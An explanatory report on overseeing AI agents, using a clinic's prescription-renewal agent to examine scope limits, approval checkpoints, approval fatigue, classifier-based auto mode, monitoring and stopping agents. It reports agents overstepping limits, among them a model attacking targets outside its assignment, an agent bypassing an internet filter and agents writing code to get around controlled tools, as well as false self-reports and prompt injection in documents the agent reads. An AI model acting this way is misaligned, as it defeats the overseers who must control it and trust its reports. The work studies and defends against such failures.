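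The patient has no place in either ranking unless he uses the agent himself. By default, the agent should treat a letter or an email it opens as information, not instructions. This defends against prompt injection, in which an outsider hides commands in material the agent will read. But it also means that "please don't send my tablets, I've been bleeding" doesn't count as an order to stop. The agent should still take the message into account, and OpenAI asks its models to consider third parties' preferences when they interpret instructions. The clinic could remove the doubt with a developer-level rule that any such message halts the renewal.

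### Written limits and enforced limits

The Model Spec requires an agent and its user to share a clear "scope of autonomy", which covers the goals the agent may pursue, the side effects it may cause and when it must pause. In one example, a user asks for a business trip to London. The assistant proposes a budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour deadline, and waits for confirmation before booking anything. Every scope must include a time at which the agent stops until someone confirms a new scope, and any agents it delegates to must work within the same scope.

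Whether such a limit holds depends largely on where it is set. If the clinic writes "never renew opioids" in the agent's instructions, the model has to read the rule, interpret it correctly and follow it. If the prescribing tool rejects opioids, the renewal fails whatever the model does. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) write in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that an instruction makes a violation less likely, whereas an access control removes that type of action from those available. OpenAI seems to agree, since it wants scopes recorded in fixed fields, such as allowed tools and maximum cost, so that the surrounding platform can enforce them.

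Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect its constitution, and OpenAI gives several reasons why its own models may not always follow its written rules. Training may lag behind the latest version of the rules, it can accidentally teach conflicting behaviour, and it can't cover every situation. A model may also produce the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in new situations.

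Several tests in 2026 exposed this weakness. In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for public release in October, after the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute had tested a pre-release version of the preceding model, GPT-6 Astra, in a simulation. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that the model carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off during the test, so the figures don't describe the product customers use.

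These tests used very capable models, mostly in settings very different from a doctor's surgery, so the clinic can't use them to estimate how often its agent would ignore an instruction. They do suggest that a more capable model won't necessarily keep to its scope more reliably. The clinic would be unwise to rely on instructions alone for a limit that its software could enforce.

Enforcement can fail too. On 20 September an OpenAI agent in a training run got past a filter on internet addresses and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). A court is now considering whether such safeguards are adequate. Blycha and colleagues report that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over alleged cyberattacks involving its agents, including the July incident at Hugging Face, a platform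 for sharing AI models.

Some limits have to remain written instructions because no fixed rule can express them. The clinic can block opioids in software, but it can't write an access right for "don't alarm the patient". For risks like this, IMDA considers it safer to have a second model check the first one's output than to rely on a fixed rule, although the second model can also make mistakes.

### Rules about a sequence of actions

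Access rights apply to one action at a time, but some violations occur only when an agent combines several. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads a confidential database and then sends an email outside the company. The agent may have permission for both, since each is harmless in many tasks, but together they could leak confidential data. Ordinary access control can't distinguish harmless uses from a leak because it doesn't account for the agent's earlier actions.

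One proposal is to use rules, or "policies", that apply to the agent's whole path. Before each action, software outside the agent evaluates a function π(A, P, s, Σ), where A is the agent's identity, P is the list of steps it has completed, s is the action it proposes and Σ is a shared record of what all the organisation's agents have done. The function returns the probability, from 0 to 1, that the action would break the rule. Access control is a simple case that uses only A and the type of action, and returns 0 for a permitted action and 1 for any other.

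The shared record matters when a violation involves two agents. At a bank, for instance, an agent that advises on a confidential merger might pass work to one that trades shares. Each could stay within its own permissions while information crossed a barrier the law requires. A rule applied to only one agent's path might miss the violation.

Under one such rule, the clinic's agent could renew a prescription only if it had already opened, during the same task, every hospital letter that had arrived since the patient's last prescription. If any of those letters is missing from P, the function returns 1 and the software blocks the renewal. The software must get its list of letters from the records system, not from the agent. The rule would then block the blood thinner renewal if the agent overlooked the letter about the ulcer, but not if it opened the letter and failed to see why an ulcer mattered.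 A stricter version could require a doctor's decision whenever there is a new letter.

When several rules apply, Kaptein and colleagues combine their results as 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…, so two rules that return 0.1 and 0.2 give 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.28. The formula treats the rules as independent, and many low values can combine into a high one. Ten rules that each return 0.1 give about 0.65, which might block an action that no single rule would have stopped. Kaptein and colleagues therefore recommend first running new rules in a mode that records what the rules would have done without blocking anything.

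The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. Two of the three authors are affiliated with Kyvvu, which is developing software of this kind. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that the company's scores are ratings of seriousness rather than measured probabilities. That distinction matters less for the clinic's rule, which can only return 0 or 1. They expect most useful rules to be of that type.

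### What limits can do about choices nobody foresaw

People who set limits in advance can't know what an agent will do. The same agent may take different steps on two attempts at the same task, so there is no single procedure to inspect beforehand. Restrictions can also lead it to use methods that nobody considered. Kaptein and colleagues describe an agent that writes its own code to send email, bypassing the tool its operator controls. A rule about sequences of actions doesn't help if the software that applies it never receives the message.

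This is a good reason not to rely on a list of forbidden behaviours. It's less persuasive against limits on outcomes, which don't require anyone to predict what the agent will do. Terminal 3's ceiling limits the total payment whether the agent misreads an expense claim, follows a malicious instruction or does something nobody has thought of, provided that every payment has to pass through the hardware that checks it. Blycha and colleagues make a related point about negligence law. The kind of harm generally has to be foreseeable, but the exact way it came about doesn't, so a clinic couldn't excuse itself by saying that its agent was unpredictable.

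An agent can still do serious damage without exceeding any limit. The cap of 50 renewals an hour restricts how many patients a fault can affect before someone notices, but it doesn't protect the first of them. Tighter limits reduce this risk but also prevent some useful work. As Kaptein and colleagues observe, a system that blocked every task would have no violations but would be useless. IMDA leaves each organisation to decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable. For a medicine that can cause a fatal bleed, the clinic might reasonably decide that it isn't, and stop the agent from renewing it without a doctor.

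## Requiring human approval before an agent acts

If the clinic requires a doctor to approve every blood thinner renewal, the agent has to wait for her decision each time, and she is "in the loop" for those medicines. A badly designed approval step can delay treatment without protecting patients. The clinic and its supplier have to decide which actions need approval, what the doctor sees, how she can respond, and what the agent does if she doesn't.

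### From the request to the answer

The process begins when the agent proposes an action that matches a rule. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has broad rules in Manual mode and stops to ask before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. The clinic's prescribing software could enforce a rule as narrow as a list of medicines.

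The overseer then receives a request. In one product for agents that operate a computer, the request is a card showing the app, the action, what the agent will click and any text it is about to type (Osaurus' *Computer Use*). At the clinic, the card might read "Prescribing system: renew warfarin, 28 days, Mr Hall". This card could be accurate and still leave out the ulcer, so the doctor also needs the recent hospital letters.

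The description of the action can also be wrong. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) watched eight people supervise commercial agents. They found that the most frequent error was a mismatch between the action an agent listed and the one it carried out. For example, an agent booking a trip listed a click on 4 July when the screenshot showed 9 July selected. An approval card should therefore take its details from the command the software is about to run, not from the agent's summary.

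The simplest answers to an approval request are to allow or deny the action. A doctor may also want to change it (14 days of tablets instead of 28), ask for more information or take over the case. Claude Code users can also click "don't ask again", which approves future actions as well as the current one. The user is then changing the agent's limits in the middle of a task, usually while trying to get it finished. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 62% of users have either clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer, or used a mode that skips permission checks.

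If nobody answers, the agent can wait, treat the silence as a refusal, ask someone else or go ahead. If it goes ahead, the doctor is only on the loop. IMDA advises that the agent shouldn't proceed, and a prerelease Microsoft feature lets the operator name a person for the agent to contact when it needs confirmation. But stopping isn't always safe. A patient who goes several days without his blood thinner may have a stroke, so the clinic needs a deadline after which an unanswered request goes to another doctor.

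### When an agent should ask

Most advice on when to require approval relies on some mix of irreversibility, high stakes and uncertainty. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026), for instance, recommends confirmation when the next action is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the agent's ordinary scope. It also calls for explicit oversight rules for the payments, deletions and messages that IMDA names, as well as for password handling and permission changes.

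Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two incidents that combine these conditions. In the first, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code). The agent found branches on the shared server that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. In the second, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to a colleague. In both cases, the danger came from an ordinary but vague request followed by an action that was hard to undo.

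When deciding which actions need human approval, an operator has to consider how bad an error would be and how likely someone is to correct it in time. This is roughly what the Financial Stability Board means by risk-based triggers for banks. Irreversibility alone is a poor trigger. Nobody can unsend a reminder about a blood test, but a mistaken reminder does little harm. A wrong entry in a patient's allergy list is easy to correct, but it could be very serious if another doctor relies on it first.

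It is harder to write a rule that requires approval when the agent is uncertain, because an agent that has overlooked a letter has no reason to be uncertain. Users' impressions of which tasks need checking aren't much more reliable. In a later experiment by Zhou and colleagues, participants considered filling a shopping cart trivial and expected to check it less, although the agent often failed at it.

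Agents annoy users by asking for approval too rarely or too often. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) draws on 163,487 Reddit posts to classify how agents disappoint users, including by taking consequential actions without approval. It also paraphrases a user who supervised most of an agent's actions and found that this took several times longer than doing the work alone.

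### Plans, single actions, batches and finished results

An operator can reduce the number of requests by asking people to approve something larger than one action.

| What the doctor approves | Example at the clinic | What she could miss |
|---|---|---|
| A plan | "Check the record, then renew if the last check-up is recent enough" | Anything the agent overlooks once it starts |
| A single action | One renewal, just before it goes to the pharmacy | A mistake across many patients that looks reasonable in each case |
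| A batch | Forty blood pressure renewals together | The one patient who doesn't belong in the group |
| A finished result | A day's renewals and messages, all still in draft | An early mistake that the drafts don't reveal |

People seem to take plans more seriously than single actions. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that people read the plans, but not that they are better at finding dangers in them, since a user may reject a plan just because they wanted a different approach. In interviews with 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) found that planning together with the agent was already one of the main forms of oversight, along with setting controls beforehand, watching the agent work and reviewing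 the result.

However, approving a plan doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) describes a "goal-plan-execution gap", in which an agent can misunderstand the goal when planning, then lose context or misuse a tool when carrying out the plan. Mitchell and colleagues warn that experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do.

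In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four oversight strategies with 48 participants who supervised agents on live websites. The strategies differed in how the user delegated the work and how closely the user stayed involved. Agents took problematic actions less often under strategies based on planning together, but participants using these strategies were not correspondingly better at correcting such actions once they became visible. No strategy was best on every subjective measure. Interviews and comments suggested that intervention depended partly on whether participants could recognise when a risky moment needed their judgement.

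This is a good argument for approving plans, but not for relying on plan approval alone. If the clinic's doctor agrees in advance that every patient with a new hospital letter must see her before a renewal, the agent will probably propose fewer dangerous renewals, but she would still need protection against any it does propose. A checkpoint just before the renewal goes out would at least show her the actual patient, medicine and dose.

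Reviewing similar requests in batches saves time in repetitive work. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), tutors who reviewed an AI assistant's chats suggested grouping similar ones so that one judgement could cover them all, but this design was not tested. Batching also depends on how the software forms the groups, since an agent that overlooks the ulcer would put the man's renewal among the routine ones.

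Approving finished results works best when nothing has taken effect yet. Programmers often review an agent's completed changes before adding them to the live product, and the clinic could keep every renewal in draft until a doctor signs it. But finished work can look right when it isn't. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) often decided whether to examine a program further based on whether it visibly worked, which would not expose a hidden error. A mistake near the start can also spoil everything after it, so someone who checks only at the end may have to throw away a lot of work.

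### A model for placing checkpoints

Zhou and colleagues built a mathematical model of this last problem. In their first study, seven of the eight participants disliked checking only at the end. Participants mostly checked whether the result was right and, if it wasn't, looked through the steps from the beginning, told the agent how to correct the first mistake and waited for it to redo the rest. The model finds the checkpoints that minimise the expected time this process takes.

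Suppose a task has N steps. The success probability p is the chance that the agent gets a step right when everything before it is right. After a mistake, the model counts every later state as wrong until the user corrects it. The times are:

- c, the time the user needs to confirm whether the work up to a checkpoint is correct;
- d, the time the user needs to inspect one step while diagnosing where the first mistake happened;
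- r, the time the agent needs to redo one step;
- f, the time the user needs to explain the correction.

Now suppose that the user has verified everything up to step i and will next check after step j. She always spends c on that check. If the work is right, she continues from j. If it is wrong, and the first mistake was at step m, she inspects the steps from i + 1 to m and explains the correction, and the agent redoes steps m to j. Since the repeated steps can fail again, the calculation then continues from step m − 1, the last one known to be right. With the same probability and times for every step, the expected time is:

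T(i, j) = c + p^(j−i) V(j) + Σ p^(m−i−1) (1 − p) [(m − i)d + f + (j − m + 1)r + V(m − 1)]

The sum runs from m = i + 1 to m = j. V(i) is the lowest value of T(i, j) over all possible next checkpoints, and V(N) is 0 because the task is finished. A computer solves this by working backwards from the last step. In the full model, the probability and the times can differ from step to step. The model omits the agent's first attempt at each step because it takes the same time wherever the checkpoints are. The time f doesn't affect the best schedule because someone has to correct every mistake no matter when it is found.

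A two-step task shows how the schedule depends on p, the probability of success. Let c, d and r equal 1, ignore f, and first take p = 0.8. With one step left, the expected cost is V = 1 + 0.2 × (1 + 1 + V), so V = 1.75. Checking after each step therefore gives a total expected cost of 2 × 1.75 = 3.5.

If the user checks only at the end and the first step is wrong (probability 0.2), she inspects one step, the agent redoes two, and the process starts over. If the first step is right and the second is wrong (probability 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16), she inspects two steps, the agent redoes one, and one step is left to verify. The total expected effort E is therefore 1 + 0.2 × (3 + E) + 0.16 × (3 + 1.75), which gives 2.95, less than the effort of checking after each step.

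At a success probability of 0.5, the same calculation gives 8.5 for checking at the end and 8.0 for checking after each step. The order reverses because the middle check adds a fixed amount to the total but saves more as the agent becomes less reliable.

| Effect of adding the middle check | p = 0.8 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One more confirmation | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| The agent no longer has to redo step 2 after a faulty step 1 | −0.25 | −1.00 |
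| The user no longer has to inspect step 1 when step 2 fails | −0.20 | −0.50 |
| Change in expected cost | +0.55 | −0.50 |

With these times, the two schedules take the same time on average when p is about 0.62. In a longer task, a middle check could be worthwhile even at a higher success probability, because an early mistake would spoil more steps.

### How the model did in a test, and what it leaves out

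Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people from a university community supervise simulated agents that filled a shopping cart, edited an image and played a cooking game. The tasks had 8 to 16 steps, with assumed success probabilities of 87.5% to 93% per step. Each participant did each type of task once with the model's checkpoints and once with a single check at the end. The checkpoints cut the average time by 13.54%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, and 39 participants (81%) preferred them.

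Most of the benefit came in runs with early mistakes, where the time fell by about 29%. It fell by about 2% for mistakes in the middle of a task and rose by 4.5% for late ones. Every run contained a mistake. By the study's probabilities, an agent would finish about a third of such tasks without one, and the extra checks would then only add time. The saving in ordinary use could therefore be smaller, particularly with more reliable agents. The experiment also compared the model only with a check at the end, so it doesn't show that the calculated positions are better than, say, a check every four steps.

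A more serious limit for the clinic is that the model minimises time and does not account for harm. If the clinic's agent got 99% of steps right, the two-step calculation would favour one check at the end, with a time of 1.08, over a check after each step, with a time of 2.06. But if the second step sends the prescription to the pharmacy, a check at the end comes too late to stop a wrong prescription from being sent.

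Zhou and colleagues propose that future versions account for factors such as money and risk, and include compulsory checkpoints for high-stakes actions. A simple version adds a penalty of h units whenever the agent carries out step 2 after getting step 1 wrong. The middle check is then worthwhile if h exceeds 2.2 units at a success probability of 0.8, or about 97 units at 0.99. If a unit is a minute of the doctor's time, 97 units is a little over an hour and a half, and a serious bleed is worse than losing that much time. So even when an agent is reliable enough to make a check inefficient, the check may still be needed because an error could do serious harm.

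The model also assumes that the user finds the mistake whenever she checks. But in the first study, participants failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. In two of these, the agent had chosen a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport, and it wasn't clear whether that was an error. In the other three, participants noticed an unexpected result in the game but couldn't locate the original mistake. Participants had only a few tasks to check, and someone who approves actions all day may do much worse.

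### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the decline in scrutiny that follows many routine requests. Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts in figures Anthropic published in March 2026, and 97% in figures it published in August. High acceptance alone does not prove fatigue, because a perfectly attentive person would accept 97% of the commands if 97% were safe and sensible.

Better evidence comes from an experiment that Anthropic reported in August. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, and they knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more prompts.

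The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects, so they may have cared less about the consequences than ordinary users do. They also knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful. Neither effect easily explains why they did so much worse after more prompts. Even the early rate is poor for commands that Anthropic describes as clearly dangerous.

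A doctor who is professionally responsible for her patients might well do better than 13.6%. But with about 200 requests a day, she would pass her fiftieth well before lunch. If she caught only one dangerous renewal in seven, the harm at stake in each check would have to be about seven times as great to justify the same amount of her time as if she caught them all. Adding requests could even reduce safety if the routine ones make her less attentive to the few that matter.

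Some users who stop approving individual actions still oversee the agent. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that, in Anthropic's earlier study of agent autonomy, new users let Claude Code act without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Over the same range, interruptions rose from roughly 5% to 9% of turns. Experienced users may be replacing approval with monitoring, although the figures don't show whether they interrupt at the right moments.

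### Letting software approve instead

Anthropic responded to approval fatigue by taking many of the decisions away from users. In March 2026 it released auto mode, in which a second AI model, the classifier, decides whether Claude Code may proceed. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August.

Many actions don't reach the classifier. The agent can read files without a check, and it can also edit files within the project without one, because programmers can restore earlier versions. For the rest, the classifier first makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, it reviews that action again with more careful reasoning. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the material the agent has read. Anthropic withholds the explanations so that they can't influence the classifier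 towards a bad decision, and it withholds the material because it may contain hidden instructions from an attacker.

When an action is blocked, the agent looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to manual approval by the user. If the agent is running where it can't ask anyone, the software ends the process instead.

In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the testers. It stopped 800 that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only six that it would have allowed. Its performance didn't decline as sessions got longer. In real sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the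 experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work. A model also graded the harm.

There is also a practical argument for auto mode. A quarter of interactive sessions already started with permission checks switched off, so the realistic alternative is often no check at all rather than careful review of every command. A classifier that makes some mistakes is much better than no check.

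In the March tests, auto mode missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted, while it blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as having the user's consent. For example, a request to tidy up a set of code changes doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite their history. Anthropic says that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for people who review every action carefully, and it still recommends careful review for high-stakes changes. The evidence on auto mode's benefits comes mainly from Anthropic, which sells it, although outside firms ran some of the security tests.

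Mitchell and colleagues argue that relying on automation erodes the attention and skill that oversight needs. They propose instead that designers add friction at well-chosen moments and help users regain their understanding of what the agent is doing. Operators should train people to recognise fatigue and rotate them before it sets in. Auto mode's return to manual approval illustrates their concern, because it requires a person's judgement after the agent has run into repeated trouble, when that person may not have followed its work for an hour.

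This is a convincing argument against removing people from consequential decisions, but it doesn't justify asking them to approve routine actions. Approving hundreds of harmless commands is unlikely to preserve much skill, and Anthropic's testers got worse as they did it. Where people can undo most mistakes, a classifier looks better than a tired user on the present evidence. An operator could use the time it saves to have people examine plans and the few actions dangerous enough to deserve a careful look.

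The clinic couldn't simply copy auto mode, however, because auto mode's classifier doesn't see what the agent has read, including the hospital letter. It would see the nurse's request to handle repeat prescriptions and the agent's proposal to renew one, and it might reasonably allow the renewal. A classifier that read the letters could notice the ulcer, but it would also be exposed to any instructions hidden in them. For blood thinners, a doctor with the letters in front of her is safer, provided that routine renewals stay out of her queue so that she has time to read them.

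## Monitoring, stopping and reversing an agent's actions

If doctors approve only the riskiest renewals, the clinic's agent sends the rest without approval. Some of these will be wrong, and so will some that a tired doctor approved. Whether a mistake harms anyone depends on who notices it, what that person can do about it and how much time is left.

### One renewal, from live display to audit

Suppose the clinic forgot to require approval for blood thinners, and the agent overlooks the hospital letter about the man's ulcer. It opens his record at 9:00 and sends the renewal 20 seconds later. The pharmacy prepares the tablets at 11:00, he collects them at 16:00, and he takes the first one at 20:00.

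| Stage | Who holds the power | When it becomes too late for him |
|---|---|---|
| Live display of the agent's steps | The designer decides what appears; the clinic decides whether anyone watches | 20 seconds after 9:00, unless someone then cancels the prescription |
| Alert about an unusual renewal | The designer builds it; the clinic chooses the triggers and who receives it | 20:00, if someone can still reach him |
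| Pause | The nurse or doctor, if the designer has provided a control | 20 seconds after 9:00 |
| Stop | The doctor or the clinic's IT staff; the designer can also withdraw the service | 20 seconds after 9:00 |
| Reversal | The clinic can ask, but the pharmacist has to cancel the order | 16:00 for a cancellation, 20:00 for a phone call |
| Audit of past renewals | The clinic, using logs that the designer's software keeps | Already too late, though it can help later patients |

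Once a faulty renewal has gone out, a stop button of the kind Article 14 of the AI Act requires can protect only later patients. The number of faulty renewals that go out before the agent stops is roughly r × (d + a + s), where r is the rate of faulty renewals, d is the time until an alert, a is the time until someone acts on it, and s is the time the stop takes. If every renewal is faulty, the agent sends them at the clinic's cap of 50 an hour, and d, a and s are 30, 15 and 5 minutes, about 42 go out. An instant stop would prevent only about four of them. If the software held every renewal for an hour before sending it, the doctor could cancel all 42.

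### What people find when they review an agent's steps

Both the display and the audit depend on a person finding the mistake in a record of what the agent did. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three small studies of how well people do this, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The studies used an agent that browses the web and displays a "trace" of its steps, explanations and screenshots.

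In the first study, participants supervised three tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and ten of the twelve completed attempts were wrong. In six of the wrong attempts, the agent had estimated a child's price that it couldn't find. Three participants noticed this, but none of them got the right answer. Participants also found the trace long and repetitive, especially when they came back to it after doing something else.

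The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task. Participants recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each design was tested on different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. In their explanations, several participants who accepted a wrong answer wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable.

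In the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the relevant parts of the trace and compared this design with the original display. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, four in each display, with about five minutes per answer. Half of the answers were wrong. When participants correctly identified a wrong answer, they took about 230 seconds with the new design, 15% less than the 271 seconds they took with the original. With so few participants, the confidence interval for this difference includes zero.

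Accuracy barely changed. Participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly (77%) with the new design and 35 of 48 (73%) with the old one. But when they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident in it with the new design, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6.

The checklist may be partly responsible. The researchers wrote it by hand but followed the agent's account, so participants saw a green tick if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement. But participants could use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden some of the new design's advantage. People with more work to do would probably check less.

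A tick beside "recent letters checked" on the clinic's display might save the doctor time and reassure her without making her any more likely to discover that the agent had missed a letter.

### From approving each action to interrupting

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy examined how people supervise an agent in ordinary work. Experienced Claude Code users approved fewer actions but interrupted more often. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each action beforehand to stepping in when something goes wrong.

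That is plausible, but users' reasons for interrupting suggest that many interruptions were ordinary steering. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% and stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Others interrupted because they already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported the same results more sceptically, under a heading saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

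The time available to interrupt an agent also varies widely. The median Claude Code turn, meaning the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping, lasted about 45 seconds, while the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes by early January. Few people will watch for 45 minutes, so oversight of longer turns depends more on the agent stopping itself. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Such questions help only when the agent has noticed a problem.

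A later Anthropic analysis covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, but it is mainly about whether people without coding experience can direct an agent through technical work. Both datasets also predate the change that made auto mode the default, so users who shifted from approving actions to interrupting them chose to do so when manual approval was the default. Many new users now start without that default, so they may never have learned what the agent's ordinary actions look like.

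### Automated reviewers that pass cases to people

People can't watch every action an agent takes, so operators increasingly have software review them all and send selected ones to a person. The software may apply a fixed rule, such as flagging any dose above a limit, or it may be a second AI model. The important setting is how readily it flags actions.

In Anthropic's tests of auto mode, the quick first check alone missed 6.6% of dangerous actions and flagged 8.5% of ordinary ones. The two checks together missed 17% of dangerous actions and flagged 0.4% of ordinary ones. Adding the second check is defensible for a product meant to spare programmers from interruptions, but a clinic might prefer the first check alone. If the same rates applied to 200 ordinary prescription renewals a day, the doctor would receive 17 false alarms from the first check alone and about one from the two together.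 She could manage to check 17, and she would see more of the dangerous renewals.

A common objection is that an AI reviewer may have the same faults as the agent. Auto mode's reviewer is a Claude model, and withholding the agent's explanations from it doesn't help if both models misunderstand the same thing. Suppose the agent makes a dangerous mistake in 10 of every 1,000 renewals and the reviewer misses 17% of dangerous actions. The reviewer would miss an average of 1.7 of those 10 mistakes if its errors were unrelated to the agent's, but all 10 if it shared the misunderstanding that caused each one.

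Anthropic's published tests don't show how much of the 17% comes from shared faults, so the objection remains open. The objection is a good reason to use a reviewer that differs from the agent. The clinic could use a model from another company, or a database of dangerous combinations of medicines and conditions, which doesn't depend on a language model's judgement.

It should also send the doctor a random sample of the renewals that the reviewer passed. If she sees only flagged cases, she cannot learn what the reviewer misses. If she checks 300 randomly chosen renewals and finds no errors, she can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 1%, provided she would have recognised an error. A sample of that size is useful for finding a common fault but far too small to rule out a rare fatal one.

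### What a log must hold

After a mistake, someone has to work out what happened. For the blood thinner, a useful log would contain:

- the time of each step, the agent's identity and the person it was working for;
- the versions of the model, instructions and permissions in use at that moment;
- each document the agent opened, as it stood then, and each search it ran, including those that found nothing;
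- the exact command it sent to the pharmacy and the pharmacy system's reply;
- the rule, reviewer or person that allowed the action, and what that person had on the screen.

With this information, the clinic could tell which of three things happened: the agent never opened the letter, the agent opened it but failed to see why an ulcer mattered, or the hospital sent it after 9:00. In the first case, the clinic would change how the agent searches. In the second, it would send such cases to a doctor. In the third, the agent made no mistake with the information it had. An agent's summary such as "recent letters checked, no concerns" would be consistent with all three.

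A more basic problem with agents' summaries is that a language model can produce a plausible but false explanation of its own reasoning. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that such an explanation "has no necessary connection with the truth". Even a list of completed actions can be wrong. In the trace-review study, one participant believed an agent's log that listed three items as added to an online shopping cart, but the cart contained two.

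The software that carries out the agent's commands should therefore write the log, and the agent shouldn't be able to edit it. Investigators can still use the agent's explanation as a lead. The log will also contain sensitive information, though the clinic can reduce this by recording which version of a letter the agent opened instead of copying the letter.

The clinic can't create most of these records itself, because they depend on what the designer's software keeps. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs, and European standards bodies are drafting the technical details. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes the draft on logging, transparency and oversight as a confidential working document, planned to be finished in late 2026. It also concludes that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways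 nobody can trace.

### Why stopping an agent may not stop its effects

A pause keeps the agent's place in its task so it can resume later, while a stop ends the run. Sending the agent a message to pause or stop is a weak control, because it may still have working access to its tools. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation tells an agent to stop, then checks that it has ceased all activity and can't reach any system. The clinic could run one on a Sunday with test patients.

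Products for stopping agents are appearing. In Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, the security company CrowdStrike describes a tool that ends an agent's run, prevents it from restarting and cuts off its access to the organisation's network. Ariel Parnes of Mitiga, another security company, objects that the hard part is identifying which agent to stop in time and proving afterwards what it did. At the clinic, most of the 50 minutes went on noticing the fault and responding to it, which supports his objection.

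Stopping an agent, even immediately, doesn't undo what it has already done. Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch* gives the example of an agent that has sent a payment instruction to another system. Stopping the agent may not cancel the payment, so the business has to find out whether it is pending, complete or still possible to stop. Changes an agent has made to customer records also remain after it is stopped.

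Reversal works well when the operator controls the record and has kept the earlier version, as programmers usually do. Otherwise, it is a new action intended to make up for the old one. The clinic can send a cancellation for a prescription, but the pharmacist has to read it. The clinic can correct a message telling a patient that his test was clear, but he may already have cancelled an appointment. Once a patient has swallowed the tablet, the clinic can only warn him and arrange treatment.

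Agents are also harder to stop when many work at once. If one agent has passed a task to three others, ending its run may leave them working and their requests sitting in queues that someone has to find and empty. Testing each agent alone wouldn't reveal this, so the Homeland Security News Wire article recommends that drills include agents working as a team. According to Gulf News, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised in August that emergency controls may need to restrict network access and cut the links between agents and the computers running their models.

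When the work crosses several organisations, nobody can stop all of it. The clinic controls the agent, the pharmacy controls the order and the AI laboratory controls the model. Reed and colleagues argue that no single party in such a chain has a complete picture of how the system works. Anthropic, one such laboratory, has no reliable way to connect the separate requests that a customer's agent makes into one session, so it may process the request that reads the letter and the request that renews the medicine without being able to tell that they are related.

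Regulators have even less chance of intervening in time. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt argue in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that the occasional checks available under the AI Act don't equip authorities to oversee agents or intervene in their actions. Reed and colleagues go further and consider supervision after the event ineffective for managing risk. That seems too strong for the clinic, where an audit comes too late for the first patient affected by a mistake but can prevent the same mistake from happening again.

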